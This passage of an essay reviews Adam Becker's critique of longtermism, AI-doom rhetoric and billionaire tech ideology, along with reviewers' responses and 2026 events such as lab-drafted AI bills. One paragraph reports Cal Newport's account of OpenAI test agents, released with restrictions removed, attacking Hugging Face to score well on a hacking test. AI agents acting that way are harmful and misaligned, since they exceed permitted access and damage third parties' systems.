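Becker thinks longtermists underrate climate change, a disaster that has already begun. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century at about one in 1,000, compared with one in six for all causes combined. Becker writes that Ord and MacAskill are "out of step with the scientific mainstream opinion" on what extreme warming would do to civilization. He accuses them of failing to imagine how warming could make other dangers worse, and of not listening to experts they had contacted themselves.

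In the comments under his post, Del Río checked the footnotes behind this claim. Note 16 cites a philosopher's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a citation Del Río suspects is a mistake. Note 14 cites an article by Émile Torres, a former longtermist and now one of the movement's fiercest critics. Torres had contacted several leading researchers, and Del Río complains that Torres selected them. He adds that Becker's chapter relies mainly on two other experts, Luke Kemp and Andrew Watson.

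These experts may well be right, but a few opinions cannot establish what most climate scientists think. Del Río has not shown that the mainstream agrees with Ord either, and he admits he lacks the expertise to judge. One commenter said nobody seems to have surveyed climate scientists on how likely such a catastrophe is.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing extinction with existential risk. If warming destroyed industrial civilization, and the survivors could never rebuild it because the easily reached coal had all been burned, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. A commenter cites a 2023 estimate by Richards and colleagues that warming of 8 to 12°C could starve about six billion people by 2100, but thinks it far too high because the researchers assumed that the area of cropland would stay the same. Even that many deaths would leave roughly two billion or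 more people alive. A scientist could therefore think extinction from warming almost impossible and still find Ord's one in 1,000 estimate of existential risk too low.

Becker also complains that once longtermists call a threat existential, no lesser threat can outweigh it. The commenter who proposed the settlements disagrees, and gives a rough calculation. If humanity needs 80 more years to reach safety in space, and each year carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that sends it back to early 20th-century technology, it has a 92% chance of getting there. After such a collapse, people would have to start again with less fuel and fertilizer and might need 320 to 1,600 years, which would lower their chance to between 73% and 20%. On these numbers, a collapse that most people survived would be between a fifth and four-fifths as bad as extinction. Longtermists who accept this could rank climate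 change above AI if they thought climate change was much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The commenter says the numbers are guesses, but the calculation shows that longtermists can weigh a lesser disaster against extinction.

### Whether to add up lives at all

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Becker objects to adding up wellbeing in this way, so he would not want to settle the matter with better numbers. He told Hendrix that people who see the universe in utilitarian terms treat it as a store of resources to use efficiently, and miss much of what makes life good. He calls this attitude Taylorist, after Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers to get more out of them.

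Becker particularly dislikes the total view, on which a world is better the more wellbeing it contains, whoever has it. A world of ten billion very happy people with 100 units of wellbeing each contains one trillion units. A world of two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with one unit each, contains two trillion. On the total view, the second world is better, an implication philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Becker also compares utilitarians' willingness to let ends justify means with that of Lenin and Mao.

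Del Río, who does not call himself a utilitarian or a longtermist, thinks this comparison is unfair. He says nearly all utilitarians accept that people should follow rules and be honest, because societies go badly when everyone calculates the consequences for themselves. He adds that large numbers cause problems for every moral theory. Someone who would never kill one person to save five may waver if it would save 100,000. Longtermists do not need to hold the total view, since one can want humanity to survive without wanting as many people as possible.

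Becker has a stronger example in a 2013 doctoral thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. According to Dan Falk's 2025 review in Undark, Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country probably does more for the long-term future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries can change more. Becker takes this to mean that lives in Mozambique matter less than lives in the United States. Beckstead was comparing the effects of saving people, not their worth, but anyone who acted on his argument alone would still help an American before a Mozambican.

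Effective altruists have paid for malaria nets and sent cash directly to poor families, and Del Río complains that Becker's chapter hardly mentions it. He adds that MacAskill and Ord give away up to 50% and 30% of their incomes, respectively. This giving counts against Becker's suggestion that the movement has turned away from people alive now, though it doesn't show that the longtermist calculation is sound.

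## Whose interests these ideas serve, and how reviewers judged the book

Becker calls the existence of billionaires "the fundamental problem at the core of this book" and says it is why he wrote a polemic rather than "a quirky tour of wacky ideas" (quoted in Tushnet 2026, *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*). He argues that their visions of the singularity and cities on Mars help powerful people now, whether or not they come true.

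### What the visions do for the powerful

People who believe they are about to save humanity can justify spending almost any amount of money and energy. Becker told Hendrix that technology billionaires have found a philosophy that convinces them their interests match humanity's. He said it gives them "moral absolution" and lets them stop worrying about legal and ethical limits. His example was Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive. By Becker's account, Schmidt argued that the world will miss its climate goals anyway, so it should use even more energy to reach AGI quickly and let the AGI solve the problem.

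A bigger example came in June 2026, when SpaceX first sold shares to the public and the sale briefly made Musk the world's first trillionaire. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that a major part of the company's pitch to investors depended on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so it is hard to tell how much of its value of more than $2 trillion comes from that claim. But if investors believed the claim, it made Musk richer long before anyone could check whether it was true.

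Becker also thinks the visions turn political problems into technical ones. He writes that global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war are problems "of persuasion and justice and fairness". People who see them as engineering problems will want engineers to take charge, and he told Truthdig that those engineers would have no democratic accountability. Tushnet, a legal scholar, illustrates his point with disease. Scientists learned how to prevent polio and other illnesses, but some diseases they had beaten are spreading again because people hindered prevention. Her example also shows why technology matters, since political agreement could not have prevented polio before there was a vaccine.

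Finally, Becker says that talk of a distant paradise or apocalypse distracts from harm people are suffering now. This is plausible for money and politicians' time, which are limited. It is less obvious for public concern, because someone who fears superintelligence can also object to a polluting data centre. Becker would need to show that work on the distant future has displaced work on present harms.

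### Money, politics and race

Becker connects these ideas to power most directly through funding. Moskovitz and other wealthy donors have paid for the work of longtermists at Oxford, and Becker refers to the billionaires' "kept intellectuals". The funding explains why the ideas spread so far, but it doesn't show that the donors chose the conclusions, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about superintelligence long before the subject was profitable.

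In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) notes that Becker spends only about a page on the well-funded Washington think tanks that have taken up the idea of technological salvation. Farrell adds that AI companies can shape debate because they hold nearly all the data on what the newest systems can do. He also cites research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that effective altruists built up the field of AI safety around their concern with alignment.

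Farrell concludes from off-the-record conversations that prominent Biden administration officials thought something like the singularity was close. He says this was the main reason they stopped China from buying the most advanced AI chips. If he is right, the ideas have been very influential but have not always helped the industry. The restrictions cost Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, sales in one of its largest markets.

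Becker also sees a political programme in these ideas. He told Hendrix that it is libertarian, because its supporters want to dismantle government, and authoritarian, because they want a single leader to replace democracy. In his account, the leader would eventually be an AI, and business executives would rule until then. He connects this with Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a monarchy and whom JD Vance has praised. Yarvin once suggested replacing government employees with people loyal to an autocratic leader. This is good evidence about Yarvin and his admirers, but MacAskill and Yudkowsky have not called for a monarchy.

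Becker traces part of the ideology to eugenics, the movement to improve the human population through selective breeding. He told Hendrix that the concept of general intelligence has "a long and racist history", and his book discusses racism and sexism among rationalists and effective altruists. Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a similar argument about TESCREAL, their acronym for transhumanism, singularitarianism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and two related views, which they treat as one ideology. In a review of the book, Karpf recommends it as an easier introduction to these beliefs than the "intimidating" acronym.

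Some of the evidence of racism is plain. In *Yes We Can*, his Dublin Review of Books review, Fanning quotes Yarvin's claim that a good "human breeder" could turn Aboriginal Australians into Ashkenazi Jews within 20 or 30 generations. Fanning is less careful when he says that Musk and Thiel were born in South Africa and seem sympathetic to apartheid. Thiel was born in Germany, and a birthplace is not evidence of anyone's politics. The history of intelligence testing is a good reason to distrust people who rank human groups by intelligence, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could outwit all humans.

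### What Becker knows about motives

Becker has good evidence for what his subjects have published and whom they fund, but much less for why they believe what they do. His best case is Kurzweil, whose father died early. Karpf says Becker treats Kurzweil kindly and explains how this loss led him to build a philosophy around conquering death. But the introduction to the Truthdig interview attributes the entire movement to a "primordial fear of death", and one man's history is not enough evidence for that.

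Becker admits he is guessing about the others. He told Hendrix that if he were to do some "irresponsible psychoanalyzing", he would say the billionaires do not feel safe and think no amount of control could be enough. He also repeated Kurt Vonnegut's story about a party at a very rich man's house. When Vonnegut marvelled at the wealth, his friend Joseph Heller said that the two of them had "enough", which their host never would.

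Becker is not always so careful. He told Duran that Altman's wish to gather nearly all the world's wealth in one company was a subtext, but he told Hendrix that Altman had stated this goal in a New York Times interview. The newspaper's 2023 article described a plan for OpenAI to capture much of the world's wealth and then redistribute it. Becker may doubt that the redistribution would ever happen, but he should have mentioned it.

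Becker's main remedy is to do away with billionaires, regardless of anyone's motives. He calls this "an investment in the political stability that makes prosperity possible". According to Fanning, the book proposes a severe wealth tax that would start at half a billion dollars. Becker argues that nobody earns a fortune alone, because markets need infrastructure, health care and education, which society as a whole provides. He also told Hendrix that the rich should want a fairer arrangement for their own safety, since revolutions of every kind are bad for business.

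Fanning agrees with the aim but expects the billionaires to avoid the tax, as they have avoided others. He thinks only regulation can hurt them and that it will have to come from Europe. The tax would also leave much of the AI industry as it is. Google and Microsoft belong mostly to large numbers of shareholders, and they could keep building data centres in a country with no billionaires. Becker does not claim to have a complete plan, and writes in a passage printed in the NZ Herald that he "can't offer a specific future as an alternative".

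### "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying"

Becker applied this political argument to AI doom in September 2025, when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Atlantic under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A useful idiot is someone who sincerely helps a cause without realizing it. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion, writes that Becker regards most technology experts who talk about an AI apocalypse as "grifters" but accepts that some mean it. Becker thinks even the sincere ones "serve the same interests" as people who expect superintelligence to solve every problem. To him, Yudkowsky and Soares's book repeats the executives' "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation", though it may look like a plain warning.

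The argument depends on how listeners interpret a warning that AI could kill everyone, which also implies that AI will be immensely powerful. Investors may conclude that it is worth a great deal of money, and governments may decide to build it before their rivals do. Johnson compares this with the film director François Truffaut's remark that anti-war films end up glorifying war. He also describes a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon, evidently to help sell its Alexa+ assistant, shows it killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

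Becker has some historical support. Yudkowsky, who wanted to prevent a disaster, helped start the AI race he now wants to stop. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) credits him with helping introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the early warnings "intoxicating" and mentions the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI.

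It is much harder to see how Yudkowsky's present demands help the companies. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he and Soares call for "backing off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future". *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes their book in its subtitle as an "extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". If governments agreed to the proposal, OpenAI would lose the product it has promised its investors. The two men share some of the billionaires' hopes for the distant future, even if their interests today are opposed. Arc Magazine's reviewer notes that they think a safe superintelligence would be desirable in the end, and that they play down their transhumanism to build a broad coalition.

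Johnson quotes a stronger version of the charge from Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* also appeared in 2025. They write that nearly all "AI Doomers" think AI development is a net good, or "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". That describes some executives well, but not people who want a ban. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, as Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports, and his company keeps building more capable models.

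Even a complete account of motives would not settle whether the danger is real. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglars, but the threat of burglary is still real. The profit does affect how much to trust the company's warnings. Similarly, Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us" is weak evidence of danger if such remarks help him raise money.

A similar dispute followed a 2026 book by the technology activist Cory Doctorow. In *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, an EA Forum reviewer who admires Doctorow's work argues that people worried about AI should adopt his criticism but reject his claim that the risk is invented. Becker's readers could do the same. Del Río, who criticized the chapter on longtermism, is less impressed with Becker's politics and calls them a familiar left-wing critique, which is fair but doesn't show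 that the critique is wrong.

### The Anthropic statements of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then estimated a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans in roughly the next ten years. By 10 September Fortune (2026) had published an article on why Coxon's warning went viral.

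Several writers responded much as Becker had a year earlier. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Serazio made the same case to Fortune's business readers in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), Jones called the warnings "criti-hype", criticism so exaggerated that it works as promotion. He complained that journalists repeated the percentages without asking for evidence, and said there was no evidence that AI could improve itself. METR's measurements at Anthropic, published about a week later, are evidence that AI already speeds up the research that improves it, though not that it can do that research alone.

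The theory that warnings of AI doom are a sales pitch fits Coxon badly, because he gave up his job. Anthropic may still have benefited from the publicity, so Becker's category of the sincere but useful believer is more helpful here than a charge of fraud.

Becker appeared that month on *Better Offline*, a podcast critical of the technology industry, with Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work. The day after the Anthropic employees spoke, Newport had argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that enlarging language models will not be enough. But he thinks that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way.

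His example is from the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Newport, OpenAI had removed restrictions from the agents and released them into a poorly secured environment because it wanted a high score on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway and hoping one will finish the route without crashing. He accepts that OpenAI may also have wanted to impress investors before selling shares. But the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he thinks belief drives their worst decisions.

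Newport's version of the argument is stronger than the sales-pitch theory in one respect, because it explains why sincere people do dangerous things without assuming they are secretly greedy. It also leads him to a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's, since both now want outsiders to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, but they disagree about what the restraint would prevent. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". One of his readers found his confidence about missing breakthroughs hard to follow, replying that the leading models had gone from below 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, to solving it within the year.

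### What the companies ask for

The rules that companies propose may be better evidence of their interests than their warnings are. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The people who evaluate AI models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

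Becker's supporters can read the bill as confirmation, because a company whose staff talk about extinction drafted rules that would seldom have stopped it from releasing anything and would have removed some stricter ones. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a modest law is better than an ambitious one that Congress rejects. The episode is also evidence that not everyone who believes in the danger serves the industry, since safety advocates led the opposition and got the company to promise changes.

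OpenAI's proposal is harder to interpret. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

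Someone who fears AI doom can welcome the announcement because the company that did most to start the race is admitting that the race needs limits. Becker's supporters can reply that it also advertises how powerful OpenAI expects its models to become, and that the companies would be setting their own limits, using a measure suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist. They can add that an agreement among the leading companies might make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Both readings fit the proposal, which has not yet required OpenAI to sacrifice anything. If the company delayed a profitable model because an outside body told it to, the cynical reading would become much harder to defend.

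### The reviews

Reviewers mostly liked the book, and several valued it for what it leaves out. Farrell writes that it is about the idea of AI and barely covers AI as a working technology, such as the systems that simulate protein folding or the weather. He means this as praise, because far fewer books explain the myth than the technology. He republished the review the following year as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026), introducing Becker's as a "great book". But readers cannot learn from a book about the myth how much of it engineers are turning into fact, and that question has become more pressing since 2024.

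Farrell also wonders whether a quest for eternal life persuaded people to pay for AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative. He draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who held that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, and so helped to create modern capitalism. Farrell leaves the question open, but if it did, the belief in technological salvation produced something useful even if it is false. Becker's argument leaves little room for that possibility.

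Becker's friend Karpf calls the book a "masterclass" in taking silly ideas seriously enough to refute them. He particularly admires the chapter on Kurzweil, where Becker argues that innovation only seems to speed up exponentially because people remember recent inventions in much more detail than old ones.

In Science News, Ashley Yeager accepts Becker's diagnosis and finds his argument that technology cannot solve political problems convincing. Yeager recounts his test of ChatGPT, which he asked whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain. It answered that other structures were visible too, including the Eiffel Tower and skyscrapers in Dubai. The example shows what one chatbot got wrong before the book went to press, but Becker uses it to support a general claim that such errors will continue until an AI understands how words relate to things.

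Tushnet, writing in November 2026, is just as favourable. She describes the book as a tour of "the dumb things that rich white men in Silicon Valley believe", and picks out two arguments Becker takes from others. In one, the philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the Seven Years' War affected almost every country, yet more than 250 years later nobody can say whether it left them better or worse off. He argues that longtermists can hardly do better at predicting how today's choices will affect the chance of extinction centuries from now. This is a serious problem for plans to shape the distant future, but less so for preventing an extinction that might happen within a few decades.

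The other argument comes from Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, who imagines Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. He argues that Einstein's intelligence would not help him, so a superintelligence might also struggle to make people do what it wants. But people decide where their cats live and usually manage to get them to the vet.

Reviewers' criticism of the book is milder than their praise but more useful. The Atlantic's reviewer, in an extract on Book Marks, calls it a "much-needed reality check" but asks whether Becker's argument "occasionally goes too far", since most technologists are not as blinkered as he sometimes suggests. Wood makes a harsher form of the same objection on his blog, dw2, where he complains that Becker attacks strawmen.

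Another reviewer, excerpted on the website 3 Quarks Daily, finds the book "tonally lumpy" and doubts that the billionaires sincerely believe what they say, though Becker insists that they do. Farrell largely agrees with Becker about the wider community and thinks most of its members are no more hypocritical than other people, but he makes an exception for founders whose next round of funding depends on not understanding their critics. The disagreement matters for what Becker hopes to achieve, because a good refutation might change some minds among the billionaires or their employees if the billionaires believe in technological salvation. If they only find the idea convenient, they can keep the money and switch to another justification.
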